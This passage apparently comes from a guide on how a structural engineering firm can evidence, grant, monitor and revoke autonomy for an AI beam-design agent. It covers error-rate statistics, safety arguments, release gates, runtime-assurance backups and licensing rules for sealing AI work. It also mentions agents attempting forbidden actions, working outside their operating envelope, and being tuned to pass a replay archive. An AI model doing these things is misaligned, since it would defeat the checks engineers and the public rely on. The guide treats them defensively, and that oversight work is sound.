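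Suppose the agent makes a serious error in a share p of cases. The chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

A run without errors therefore never shows that the error rate is zero. It only rules out rates above the bound, at 95% confidence.

| Independent cases | Serious errors found | 95% upper bound |
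|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 0 | Just under 1% |
| 299 | 1 | About 1.6% |
| 473 | 1 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | 0 | Just under 0.1% |

If the agent makes one error in 299 cases, the firm cannot claim an error rate below 1%. It would have needed 473 cases to make that claim with one error, and it should choose the number of cases before it starts. It cannot repair the agent, drop the failed case and keep the other 298, because those results came from the unrepaired version.

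The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but repeated trials of one scenario are not. In the generic set-up of StructureClaw-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 40.0% of attempts and succeeded all three times in 40.0% of scenarios, which is possible only if it succeeded either three times or never in each scenario. The second and third trials showed that the model was consistent, but they added no information about other structures.

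Qin and colleagues allow for this in their uncertainty ranges by averaging the three trials of each scenario and treating the 50 scenarios as the sample. A perfect score on the standard group would support an error rate below 5.8%, compared with 2.0% for 150 independent cases. Geng and colleagues likewise ran their system ten times on each of 20 frames. The repeats exposed one frame on which it was right only 60% of the time, but the 200 runs still cover only 20 frames.

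Real projects have the same problem, because the beams in one building often share a floor load. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with a formula that gives a rough guide here:

effective cases = N / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

N is the number of beams, m is the number per building, and r measures how strongly errors cluster within a building, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (either all its beams are wrong or none are). With 80 beams per building and an assumed r of 0.1, the divisor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is 8.9. The firm would then need about 2,660 beams, from 34 buildings, to match 299 independent cases. If one misread load always makes every beam in the building wrong, r is 1 and the firm would need 299 buildings.

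The cases must also be representative of the whole operating envelope, including beams near its limits. The firm can add difficult cases but should report them separately.

Checkers also miss errors. If they catch 80% of serious errors, finding none in 299 checked cases supports a true rate below about 1.25%. To support a rate below 1%, the firm needs 373 checked cases with no serious errors found.

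### Failure probability and design errors

An error rate of 1%, or even 0.1%, looks far too high compared with EN 1990's target failure probability of about 7 in 100,000 over 50 years (a reliability index of 3.8). Showing that an agent makes serious errors less often than 7 times in 100,000 would take more than 40,000 independent cases without a serious error.

But the two figures measure different things. The failure probability leaves out gross human errors. The design-error rate is the share of designs that contain a serious mistake when the engineer issues them. A correct design can still fail in an extreme storm, and one with a serious mistake may stand for 50 years because the full design load never arrives. The European Commission's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (JRC, 2024) deals mainly with the uncertainties behind the failure probability. Designers handle these uncertainties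 through safety factors or probabilistic methods.

A simple product connects the two:

added failure probability = design-error rate × chance that such an error causes failure

Suppose 0.1% of beams go into the building with a serious error, and 5% of those beams fail within 50 years because of it. The errors add 5 in 100,000 to the failure probability, which is almost as much as the whole target. At an error rate of 1%, they add 50 in 100,000, about seven times the target. The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure would differ greatly between a slightly undersized beam and a missing brace. Even so, a requirement of "below 1%" may be good enough for an agent whose work people check thoroughly, but it seems much too weak for one that releases beams unchecked.

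Existing buildings do not match the target exactly either. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports that average calculated reliability generally exceeds the target but varies widely, and that a non-negligible share of design situations fall short.

The error rate of the firm's own engineers on the same work is a more useful comparison for a decision about autonomy. Figures from outside the firm may be hard to find. Ren (2024) writes that human error is treated less systematically in architecture and construction than in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing. The referee in shadow running can supply the engineers' error rate.

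### Track record against a safety argument

People disagree about whether a long record of good work is enough to raise a level. The alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that states a claim, the reasons to believe it and the evidence for each reason.

A track record includes strange briefs and late changes that no tester would have invented, and it does not depend on anyone correctly predicting how the agent will fail. If checkers have gone through the beams of 299 varied buildings and found nothing wrong, that is strong evidence and hard to dispute, regardless of theory.

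A record of buildings that have not collapsed is much weaker evidence. At the EN 1990 target, a beam's chance of failure averages about 1.4 in a million per year, so 10,000 beams over five years should produce about 0.07 failures. If the agent had made those beams ten times as likely to fail, the expected number would rise to only about 0.7, and the firm would still see no failures about half the time. The record therefore has to count errors that checkers find. It also covers only the kinds of project the agent has already done.

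A safety argument can support a lower error rate with fewer cases, by combining evidence about separate safeguards. Suppose the firm wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of the beams the agent merges have a misread load. Testing this directly takes 2,995 clean cases. Instead, it could show two things:

1. The agent misreads fewer than 1% of loads. This takes 299 clean cases.
2. A separate comparison with an engineer's load table catches at least 90% of misread loads. This takes 29 planted errors, all caught, because a check that caught only 90% would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time.

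Multiplying the 1% bound by the 10% bound gives a bound of 0.1%, which requires 328 cases instead of 2,995. The confidence is slightly lower, because two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence hold together with at least 90% confidence.

The weak point is the multiplication, which is valid only if the comparison catches the agent's real mistakes as reliably as it catches the planted ones. If the engineer's table and the agent both rely on an outdated brief, the comparison will catch none of the resulting errors, and the conclusion could be wrong even if every number in the argument is correct. The person writing the argument may also want the agent promoted. Thorough paperwork can miss a basic error, as Sleipner A's formal quality assurance did.

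Hsu and colleagues offer a partial defence by grading evidence according to who produced it. Evidence gets the lowest grade if the owner only describes the system, the next if the owner tests it, and the highest if a qualified outsider tests it. The autonomy level, the setting, the permitted actions and the controls each get a grade, and the lowest of these becomes the overall grade. An agent with independently tested actions but untested controls would therefore get the lowest overall grade.

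A good record of fully checked work may be enough to move from level 2 to level 3, because a person still approves every package. A move to level 4 should also require a safety argument, with the record used to try to disprove it. If the firm argues that fewer than 0.1% of loads will be misread and checkers then find three misread in 500 independent cases, it should believe the checkers. Rabanser and colleagues also want the requirements to rise with autonomy. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

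### Changes that cancel the evidence

All of this evidence applies to only one version of the system, because even a small reorganisation can greatly change its accuracy. Geng and colleagues built a system in which one agent works out a frame's geometry and another turns it into code. When they merged the two agents, accuracy on three frames fell from 100% to 0% over ten runs each, although the language model, the rules and the code template were the same. The merged agent's code still ran without errors.

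A firm therefore has to record more than the name of the model. Hsu and colleagues would identify a system by its model version, surrounding software, tools, access rights, operating environment and owner, among other things. They separate changes that void the evidence from those that need partial retesting and those that have no effect. Applied to the floor-beam agent, that gives roughly the following:

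| Change | Earlier evidence it cancels | Minimum new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New language model or version | Everything for the steps that use it | Replay, then shadow running |
| Reworded instructions or new examples in the prompt | Results for the steps that use the prompt | Replay of those steps and of the whole task |
| Agents merged, split or allowed to delegate | Results for the whole task | Replay, then shadow running |
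| New tool or wider access | Evidence that the agent cannot take forbidden actions | Attempts at forbidden actions, then replay |
| New solver version or changed code that passes data to it | Analysis results | Problems with known answers, then replay |
| Gate removed or loosened | Any argument that relied on the gate | Planted errors, and a revised argument |
| New edition of the building code | Results for the rules that changed | Tests of those rules, then replay |
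| Larger operating envelope | None, but the new part starts without any | The full sequence for the new part |
| New colours or fonts in the report | None | None |

Changes in the building code are easy to overlook because the AI system itself stays the same. The amended basis-of-design standard in BSI's *Eurocode* (2026) marks altered text with tags, so an engineer can at least find the affected clauses. If several agents share one connection to the solver, changing that connection invalidates the analysis evidence for all of them.

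A supplier may update a model it hosts without telling its customers. Qin and colleagues warn that a supplier's model can behave differently over time, so later runs may not reproduce their results. A firm can require a fixed version in its contract and rerun a small set of standard cases every week to detect changes. Hsu and colleagues suggest that approval could lapse after a set number of days unless someone renews it.

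Frequent updates can prevent a firm from collecting enough live evidence. An office that completes 40 independent beam packages a month needs seven and a half months to reach 299. If its supplier replaces the model every three months, it never reaches 299 on any one version. A replay archive helps because the firm can run hundreds of old projects through a new version in days. But if developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes the archive, a good score mostly shows that they have fitted the agent to those projects. The firm should keep some projects hidden from them and add new ones regularly.

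The firm can also decline the update. For level 4 work, an older model with 299 clean cases may be better than a newer, more capable one with none.

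## Stopping, handing back and lowering a level

An agent that has completed 299 cases without a serious error may still make one in almost 1% of new cases. At that rate, an office that issues 40 beam packages a month would issue about five faulty ones a year. The firm therefore has to decide in advance what happens when someone finds one.

The 2017 edition of ISO 17757, the standard for autonomous earth-moving machines, defines a "safe state" as a condition in which a risk assessment finds the risk acceptable, whether the machine is running or shut down. In a "halted state", all motion has stopped and an operator must act before it resumes. A halted machine can therefore still be unsafe. ISO replaced this edition in 2019 and confirmed the new one in 2024, so a live site needs the 2019 wording.

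For structural work, the safe state depends on when the fault appears. The arrangement below is illustrative.

| When | Trigger | Immediate safe state | Who needs to know | What people redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During design | Missing data, a failed check, a beam outside the operating envelope | Work stays in the working copy | The engineer who set the task, and the approver | The faulty step and every later one |
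| After issue to the fabricator | Someone finds an error in released documents | A written hold on the affected pieces | Engineer of record, fabricator, contractor, and the permit authority if its drawings change | Members, connections, shop drawings and checks |
| During machine operation | A person in the zone, a lost signal, a reading outside its limit | Whatever the risk assessment chose, which may not be a standstill | Operator, people nearby, site manager | Inspection of the machine and the part-finished work |
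| After people occupy the building | An error in this building, or in another that shares its design method | Less load, temporary props, closure or evacuation | Engineer of record, owner, building authority, insurer, occupants | Assessment of the building as built, then strengthening |

### When the design agent cannot finish

The agent should refuse to run if a required value is missing, because software may otherwise fill the gap with a default. If the brief gives no load for a storage room and a program records the blank as zero, the solver runs normally and the agent sizes the beam for little more than the weight of the floor itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), which is about vehicles, drones and robots, calls for components to report "unknown" rather than silently pass on a doubtful value. For a floor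 beam, the load field would accept "unknown" and the program in front of the solver would reject it.

If a person can supply a missing value, the agent should ask for it and explain why it matters. For example, it could say that the brief gives an office load for the third floor, but the architect's latest plan shows an archive there, and that beams B12 to B19 depend on which is right. A request like "Please confirm the loads" invites a quick yes. The agent can pause work on those eight beams and continue with the others. It should not adopt a default if nobody answers, because that would be a timed veto, which is level 4. An ordinary program should also check for missing values, since the systems in StructureClaw-Bench failed to ask roughly one in every 24 necessary questions.

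PE-Loop and the Fuzhou system stop after a set number of attempts, so their failure to find a compliant design does not prove that none exists. If a script has tried every section in the catalogue and none meets the limits, a longer search is pointless and something else has to change, such as the span or the depth the architect allows. In either case, the agent should give the engineer its closest attempt and report which limit it broke and by how much.

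If revision D goes wrong, the firm can return to revision C, the last approved version. It has to restore the loads, model, sections and schedule together, because nobody approved revision C's sections for revision D's loads. Revision C can also contain the fault, for example if the agent misread a load in revision B and nobody noticed. And if the architect has moved a column since revision C, that version no longer matches the architect's layout, so the affected beams stay on hold.

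### Holding steel that the shop already has

Suppose the engineer finds after release that the agent read the 8 m beam's load as 20 kN per metre instead of 30. The engineer of record should first put a written hold on the piece, because the shop may cut the steel from the old file before anyone opens a corrected drawing. The fabricator should confirm whether the piece is on order, cut, delivered or erected.

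If the beam is already in place, the contractor needs to know how much it can carry. Its capacity of 200 kN·m allows a design load of 8 × 200 / 8², or 25 kN per metre. The connections may be weaker. If the fabricator's engineer designed them for the 80 kN that the agent's load implies, they can carry only 2 × 80 / 8, or 20 kN per metre, and that is the temporary limit. The contractor should not stack materials on that floor until somebody has strengthened both the beam and its connections.

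### Emergency stops, controlled stops and remote takeover

The 2017 edition of ISO 17757 requires a way to stop every autonomous machine from a safe distance. On a site with a remote supervision system, the operator needs an "all-stop" that halts every machine under their control. If the risk assessment requires it, the site also needs a separate "remote stop", which halts the machines within range of a mobile device. After either stop, a machine stays still until an operator intervenes. Suppliers should state the longest delay before the brakes engage. In the earlier excavator example, each second of delay adds 1.6 m to the exclusion zone.

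Stops also differ in what happens to the power. The emergency stops below come from ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). The operational stop comes from the EU Machinery Regulation, in EUR-Lex's consolidated text (2026).

| Stop | Power | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, category 0 | Goes off at once | A saw that stops quickly without power |
| Emergency stop, category 1 (a controlled stop) | Stays on while the machine brakes, then goes off | A heavy robot arm |
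| Operational stop | Stays on, while the machine monitors that it remains stopped | A pause between tasks |

According to ISO, nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing an emergency stop, so the people who plan the work have to consider them beforehand. For example, a magnetic clamp drops its steel if it loses power, so magnets and brakes may have to keep working after the stop.

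The EU regulation requires lifting machines to be built so that a load cannot fall freely, even if the power fails completely. The brake then holds the load, but the wind can still turn it as it hangs over the site, so a crane that has stopped with a two-tonne beam in the air is not yet in a safe state. People should clear the area, and the operator should lower the beam to a place chosen before the lift. If the beam already rests on its columns, the crane should keep hold of it until enough bolts are in.

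Concrete keeps hardening after the machine stops. Fresh concrete bonds poorly to a layer that has already set, so an interrupted pour can leave a weak joint. If the mix stays workable for 90 minutes and a standby pump takes 60 minutes to arrive and 20 to connect, the crew has 10 minutes to spare. If the pump can't be connected in time, the crew should end the pour at a joint position that the engineer chose in advance. The crew should protect anyone in danger before dealing with the concrete.

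Stopping only one machine can create another problem. If a concrete printer's arm stops while its pump keeps running, concrete piles up in one place. The EU regulation therefore requires that when machines are designed to work together, their stop controls also stop any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

EU law also limits remote takeover. The supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only stop it, start it or move it to safety remotely, and only while able to see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. Finishing a trench remotely requires a separate remote control, and the machine must stop by itself if the driver loses control or an expected signal does not arrive in time. ISO 17757 leaves most remote control to another standard, ISO 15817. A site cannot use remote takeover as its fallback for a lost connection, because the takeover needs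 the same connection.

### Runtime assurance

Sometimes a machine cannot wait for a person to react. Runtime assurance lets a simpler, trusted system take over when the machine gets too close to a monitored limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common form of it, the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

- a complex controller that does the normal work but that nobody has verified
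- a backup controller that keeps the machine safe
- a monitor that watches for an approaching breach of a safety limit
- a switch that hands control to the backup.

*Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. A complex controller flies the aircraft in normal use, while a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

The switch has to act while the backup can still recover. If an excavator's bucket moves towards a buried cable at 0.5 m per second, takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then slows by 1 m per second every second, it travels:

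0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5² / (2 × 1) = 0.275 m

With another 0.05 m for positioning error, the backup must take over at about 0.33 m from the cable. A larger margin is safer but causes more unnecessary stops. Neither margin helps if the cable is not where the drawing shows it.

A second copy of the complex controller would be a poor backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies can share the same design faults, whereas different algorithms or sensors have fewer failures in common. Engineers disagree about how much of the system to verify. Some put most of the effort into verifying the backup, monitor and switching logic. Others assume nothing about the backup and keep the last safe path ready for the machine to follow, much as a design office keeps its last approved version.

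In a design office, the agent would be the complex controller. The monitor would be the program that checks the agent's beams against the set limits and a hand formula, and the switch would be the release gate. The backup could be a table of standard beams that the firm's engineers calculated and checked in advance. For a span of 8 m and a load of up to 35 kN per metre, the maximum moment is 280 kN·m, so with a maximum utilisation ratio of 0.90 the table would list a beam with a capacity of at least 311 kN·m. The actual load of 30 kN per metre requires only 267 kN·m, so the beam would be about 17% stronger than necessary, but its selection would not depend on the agent.

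The table is mainly useful when there is a deadline, because a beam schedule, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually wait. Using the table also requires the right span and load, which a person should take from the original documents.

### Citicorp Center

Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in New York, opened in October 1977. It stands on four tall supports at the middle of its sides, not at its corners, and diagonal braces carry the wind forces down to them. In May 1978 its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, learned that the brace joints were bolted, not welded as he had designed them. The steel contractor had proposed the change to save money, and LeMessurier's office had accepted it without his knowledge.

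That summer, after questions from a student, he recalculated the effect of wind blowing at the building's corners, which the city's code did not require him to consider. Wind from that direction increased the wind load on half of the eight tiers of braces by 40%, and the load on their bolted joints by 160%. The joint load can rise by a larger percentage because the building's weight offsets part of the wind's pull. For example, if the wind pulls a brace apart with a force of 100 and the building's weight presses it together with 75, the joint carries 25. If the wind's pull rises to 140, the joint carries 65, which is 160% more.

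LeMessurier estimated that in any year there was a 1 in 16 chance of a wind strong enough to topple the tower if a power cut disabled its damper, a heavy moving mass that reduces swaying. With the damper working, the chance was 1 in 55. Emergency generators to keep it running could therefore reduce the risk by about 70% until the repair was complete. The owner also arranged for strain gauges and weather forecasters, and worked with the city on an evacuation plan. From August to October, crews welded steel plates over the joints at night.

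LeMessurier told his insurer, the owner and the owner's advisers about the problem. City officials also learned of it, but the public did not find out until 1995, and critics have condemned the secrecy. A fallback plan should name the person who will tell the occupants, because an owner and an engineer facing a scandal both have reasons to keep quiet.

NIST, the US standards agency, later found the corner winds less dangerous than LeMessurier had thought, so the repair may have been unnecessary. But in 1978 a leading wind-tunnel expert supported his figures. Firms will sometimes have to strengthen a building because of an estimate that later proves too pessimistic.

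### Finding every design that shares the fault

LeMessurier had to repair one building, but an agent may have made the same mistake on dozens. To find those buildings, the firm needs a searchable record for each member it issues. The record should include the versions of the AI model, prompt and solver, the revision of each source document, the load, the utilisation ratio, the checker, and the piece number on the shop drawings.

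The EU regulation requires machines to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Certain self-evolving machines must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. Both periods would be far too short for a building designed to last 50 years.

A search could then go as follows:

1. Reproduce the fault and work out what causes it. For example, the agent may misread a load table if only the table's title gives the units.
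2. Test older versions of the agent to find when the fault began, and list every design issued since then.
3. Pick out the designs whose source documents contain a table of that kind.
4. Correct the load and recheck each member, its connections and whatever supports it.
5. Sort the failures by project stage, and deal with occupied buildings first.
6. Recheck a few of the designs that step 3 left out. If any of them has the fault, the description of the cause was too narrow.

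The saved ratios make the search much faster. If the agent always read 30 kN per metre as 20, the true utilisation ratio in bending is 1.5 times the recorded one. Every beam with a recorded ratio above 0.67 therefore fails, and the firm can list those beams without opening any drawings.

### The engineer who takes over

Handing work back to an engineer is a useful fallback only if the engineer has time to do it. If the agent stops with 30 of its 80 beams unfinished, an engineer needs five hours to size the rest by hand at 10 minutes each. An engineer new to the project may need two more hours to understand it. That is manageable for one project, but if the supplier withdraws the model, six such projects could stop at once and need 42 hours of work by the same deadline. A firm should therefore let no more projects depend on one agent than its engineers could finish by hand in time.

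The engineer also needs files that open without the AI tool. These should include the current brief and plans, the accepted loads, the solver model, the last approved version, and a list of what the agent tried and which questions are unresolved.

Keeping people skilled enough to take over is harder. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens listed loss of skill among the effects that should determine how much to automate. The person taking over may have gone months without practice and is likely to get the difficult cases. A graduate who joined after the firm began using the agent may never have sized a floor by hand.

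One remedy is for engineers to do every tenth package themselves. In the earlier example, the agent saved 340 minutes on eighty beams with the shorter check, so this would add an average of 34 minutes per package. The firm would also learn its engineers' error rate. Twice a year, it could switch the agent off for an exercise and compare the engineers' speed and accuracy with their previous results. If they have become much slower or miss more errors, the firm should not rely on them as the fallback until they have practised.

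### Rules for lowering a level

The firm should write these rules when it grants a level, because after an error somebody will probably argue that it was a one-off. An illustrative set for the floor-beam agent might be:

| Trigger | What happens at once | What restores the level |
|---|---|---|
| One serious error in released work, or in work the agent merged at level 4 | Every step that contributed drops to level 2 or lower on all projects, and the search for shared faults begins | A repair, and new evidence for the repaired version |
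| Checkers' corrections exceed a set limit | The affected step drops one level | An explanation, and a return to the normal rate over an agreed number of cases |
| The model, prompt or tools change | The old level lapses for the affected steps | The replay or shadow running that the change requires |
| The agent completes work outside its operating envelope | The task stops on that project, and people recheck its earlier work | A closed gap, and a test in which forbidden requests fail |
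| A required human check did not happen | The unchecked work goes on hold | A completed check, and a checker with enough time for the next one |

One serious error is enough to justify lowering a level, because a single error in 299 cases defeats a claim that the error rate is below 1%. Some errors are expected at levels 2 and 3, so the firm should count those that checkers catch before release as corrections, not as reasons to lower the level. The level can also stay the same if the agent requests a 12 m beam and the program rejects the request, because the limit has worked.

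The firm needs a limit on monthly corrections that ordinary variation will rarely exceed. If engineers normally correct 2% of loads and check 200 a month, they should make about four corrections. Lowering the level at nine or more would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months, or roughly once every four years. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the firm would lower the level within three months about 79% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent, so one misread floor load that affects eight beams should count once. The firm also needs to investigate a sudden drop to zero, because the engineers may have stopped checking.

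Lowering the agent's level immediately creates work for engineers. If the agent handles 40 packages of eighty beams a month and each package takes 320 minutes to check, a return to level 2 requires about 213 hours of checking a month, which is more than one full-time job. A firm that has already given its engineers other work will find it hard to follow its own rule for lowering the level, so it should reserve the hours or reduce the number of packages the agent handles.

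## Who has the authority to approve

A rule for lowering an AI system's level is useless if nobody has the authority to apply it on a project that is already late. Raising a level needs somebody's authority too, and so do several other decisions that people on a building project all call "approval". Five are easy to confuse:

| Decision | What it settles | Who usually makes it in the United States |
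|---|---|---|
| Accepting a design | The structure is safe and meets the brief and the code | The engineer of record, who seals it |
| Granting a permit | The owner may lawfully build | The building official of the city or county |
| Releasing work for fabrication | The fabricator may order and cut steel | The owner or the owner's representative, relying on documents that the engineer has issued |
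| Starting a machine | It may move now, with these people nearby | The operator, under the shop or site manager |
| Raising an AI system's level | People will check less of its future work | Usually the firm's leadership, by default |

Each approval leaves something unchecked. A permit, for example, does not certify the beam sizes. Under the International Building Code, the model for most American building codes, issuing a permit does not approve a violation of the code, so an engineer whose beam is too weak cannot use the permit as a defense. A sealed and permitted design may still be the wrong one to fabricate if the owner has since changed the brief. An operator cannot know from a correct drilling file whether somebody is standing behind the steel.

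Raising a level is the least settled of the five, and it affects future beam designs. NCSEA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Program* recommends that firm leaders decide which uses of AI to approve and which to restrict. It describes policies ranging from a complete ban to strong encouragement, and notes that employees at firms without a policy often use personal chatbot accounts. A graduate at such a firm who pastes unchecked output into a beam schedule has raised a level without asking anyone. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for American engineering firms, also treats AI as an organisational risk that firms must identify and govern.

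### Decisions to keep apart

One person can reasonably make two of these decisions if neither is meant to check the other. For example, the engineer of record can accept the design and then issue the documents on which the owner's release relies. A permit is partly meant to ensure that someone outside the design team reviews the work, so neither the designer nor the supplier of the designer's software should grant it. A city loses some of this independence if it reviews plans with the same AI tool that produced them, because the city and the designer may then misread a drawing in the same way.

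In the fabrication shop, someone other than the person who edited a machine file should compare it with the released model. The operator also needs the authority to refuse to start the machine, even if someone in the office has approved the job.

Raising a level needs the most care, because the person asking for it is often the manager whose budget benefits from less checking. A technical director who does not run the project could set the highest level that the evidence supports. The engineer of record could then choose a lower level for a particular building, because the engineer's licence is at stake. An engineer who practises alone could instead pay an outside engineer to review the evidence.

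### What a seal certifies

A seal is a stamp or digital mark that identifies a licensed engineer. By applying it, the engineer states that they had responsible charge of the work, which means real control over it. An engineer who never controlled a design did not have responsible charge of it, even if the design is correct.

North Carolina's rule on professional conduct, 21 NCAC 56.0701, has long described responsible charge as control over the whole job, from research and planning through design and field supervision to review of the finished work. The rule also covers competence and public safety. According to NCDOT's *Ethics Program* (2026), training material from the state's transportation department, licensees may take on only work they are qualified to do. If somebody overrules their judgement and endangers the public, they must tell the employer, the client and the regulators what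 could happen. An engineer of record whose firm insists on an unsafe autonomy level would seem to have the same duty.

The state licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require a licensee who uses AI to keep responsible charge over "all aspects of the work".

Utah's statute, section 58-22-603, is more specific about who prepared the document. In the copy that Counsel Stack publishes, an engineer may seal a plan, specification or report in these cases:

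- The engineer prepared it personally.
- An employee, subordinate, associate or drafter prepared it under a licensee's supervision, and the person sealing it takes responsibility.
- Another licensed engineer or an architect prepared all of it. The sealing engineer must review all the work thoroughly and correct it before it goes to the building official, or to the client as a final document.
- Another licensed engineer or an architect prepared part of it. The sealing engineer must identify the part for which they are responsible, and review and correct that part.
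- Somebody whom the law exempts from licensing prepared it, and the engineer reviews and corrects it in the same thorough way.

Software is not on the list. An engineer could argue that an agent is a tool, like a solver, so the engineer "personally prepared" the beam schedule. That argument is harder to accept for an agent that read the brief, chose the loads and picked the sections than for a program that multiplies load by span. The other natural reading is that the agent is like a drafter whom the engineer supervises. The agent can't be the other licensed engineer, because it has no licence. For the same reason, the engineer can't seal only the part of the schedule that people checked and mark the rest as the AI's work. Utah allows engineers to divide a document only when a licensed professional prepared part of it.

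### Sealing work that people only sampled

Neither state's rule mentions autonomy levels, so the answers below are a judgement about how the rules would apply.

| Level | What people have done before the engineer seals | Does it fit responsible charge? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Checked every output against its source or by calculation | Yes, if the engineer also controlled the loads and the method |
| 3 | Checked the whole finished package | Yes, if the engineer set the task and its limits and the check was real |
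| 4 | Looked at samples and exceptions | Probably not, if nobody checks the rest before the engineer seals it |

If the engineer checks a random 8 of the 80 beams in a schedule, the seal still covers the 72 unchecked beams. If the agent makes a serious error in 1% of beams and the errors are independent, there is about a 51% chance (1 − 0.99⁷²) that at least one of those 72 has a serious error. The engineer's work would be hard to describe as a "thorough review", Utah's test for documents prepared by another licensed professional or an exempt person.

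The best argument for sampling is that engineers of record already do it. A principal who seals the drawings for a hospital has not recalculated every beam, and Utah's rule on supervised employees does not require that. But in a well-run office, another engineer has checked every beam before the principal samples the work. Independent reviewers in British Columbia also sample work that has already had a full check. A firm can do the same with AI by having a supervised engineer check every beam in the agent's package and the engineer of record review the loads, the structural system and a sample of the checks. This arrangement is level 3 because people check the whole package before release.

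Level 4 can still be useful inside the office. The agent could merge its own beams into the project model, so that the architect and the other engineers see current sizes without waiting. Somebody would then check all the beams before the engineer sealed the schedule. This saves waiting time but very little checking time, so a firm is unlikely to see large savings on sealed work. A firm that wants to check only a sample of the beams should first ask its licensing board in writing.

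### What the professional bodies have decided

The most detailed of the recent guidelines is the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, which regulates engineers and geoscientists in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. Under it, they remain fully responsible for AI-generated work and cannot use the software as a defence in a disciplinary hearing. They must independently verify AI-generated designs and calculations, using traditional methods or professional judgement.

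The guideline names structural design as a high-risk use that needs safeguards, such as mandatory professional review, manual checks or redundancy. In its examples, an engineer may use AI to optimise a structural design and then check the result by hand against the codes, but may not rely solely on AI for seismic analysis or submit unverified AI-generated drawings as final. The guideline would clearly not allow Level 4 release of structural drawings.

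PEGNL expects engineers to test a tool on problems with known answers and to find out where it fails. It asks for more human review of most tools built on language models, because nobody can inspect their reasoning. Engineers must record the tool, its version, what it did and how they validated the result, and must tell clients when AI materially affects a deliverable. If somebody complains, the complaints committee will look at that evidence.

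One of the guideline's minimum steps for verifying a tool, compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, is less useful because that standard covers how an organisation manages AI. A supplier could comply with it and still sell a tool that misreads load tables.

American national bodies have moved more slowly. NCEES, the council of the state licensing boards, adopted a position statement on responsible AI use in 2025, according to its *Licensure Exchange* (2025). Its *Policy manual* (2025) lists this as statement 6.10. A position statement does not bind engineers by itself. In January 2026 the Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to licensees with a warning that the state had not adopted it into law or rule, according to the board's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026).

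The council's next annual meeting had little on AI. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), the papers for the August meeting, lists 96 motions, none with AI as its stated topic. But the education committee suggested a course on keeping responsible charge when using AI, and a "living AI databank" of what each state allows. The databank would help firms that work in several states, which otherwise have to ask each board.

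Two other proposals matter more for AI than their titles suggest. One would define a seal as showing that the professional is in "responsible control" of the document. The other would change the rules on digital signatures. The NCEES model rules, a template for state rules, list conditions for a digital signature, including that it be under the sole control of the person using it, so an engineer could not lend one to an AI agent. The proposal would replace that list with a new definition, which as printed does not include the words "sole control". States that adopt the new wording would do well to keep that condition. NCEES also reports more complaints about people on freelance websites using engineers' names and seals without permission, so a seal on a drawing does not prove that the named engineer saw it.

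Board members are still forming their opinions. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, proposes that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility. She would have firms use AI for administrative work such as scheduling before using it on anything that an engineer seals. These are her own views, not NCEES policy.

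The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct effect on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. On that view, a software manager without a licence or equivalent standing could not raise the autonomy level of a beam-sizing agent. NSPE's ethics board has also considered an engineer's use of AI in Case 24-02, one of five new cases announced in *PE Matters* (2025). The engineer used AI-assisted drafting software for water infrastructure and gave the drawings only a cursory review before sealing them. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board did not object to the software itself, but it found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge.

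NCARB, the council of American architects' licensing boards, adopted its own statement on AI in 2024. According to Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* (2024), it was responding to questions about how AI might change architects' responsibility and accountability. The American Institute of Architects (AIA) influences this question more directly through its standard contracts than through any statement on AI.

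These bodies agree about who is responsible, and they leave the amount of checking mostly to the engineer. No regulator here sets a sampling rate or a maximum error rate. A firm can therefore set its own, but a disciplinary committee may judge that choice only after something has gone wrong.

### Hyatt Regency: a change that nobody calculated

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring about 200. The collapse is the standard example in engineering ethics of approval without a check.

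In the original design, long steel rods hung from the roof, passed through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway and continued down to the second-floor walkway below it. A nut under each beam held it up. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones. The upper rod would hold the fourth-floor beam, and the lower rod would hang from that beam and hold the second-floor walkway.

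The change doubled the load on the upper connection, though it looks minor on a drawing. Each walkway applied a load P at each rod. In the original design, the nut under the fourth-floor beam carried P, because the load from the lower walkway went straight up the rod. After the change, the lower walkway hung from the fourth-floor beam, so the same nut carried 2P.

The National Bureau of Standards investigated and found that even the original connection had only about 60% of the strength the city's code required. Doubling the load left it with about 30%. The engineers had stamped the fabricator's drawings, but neither they nor the fabricator had calculated the connection, and each had reason to think the other had. Missouri later revoked the licences of the engineer of record and the project engineer, and an appeal court upheld the discipline.

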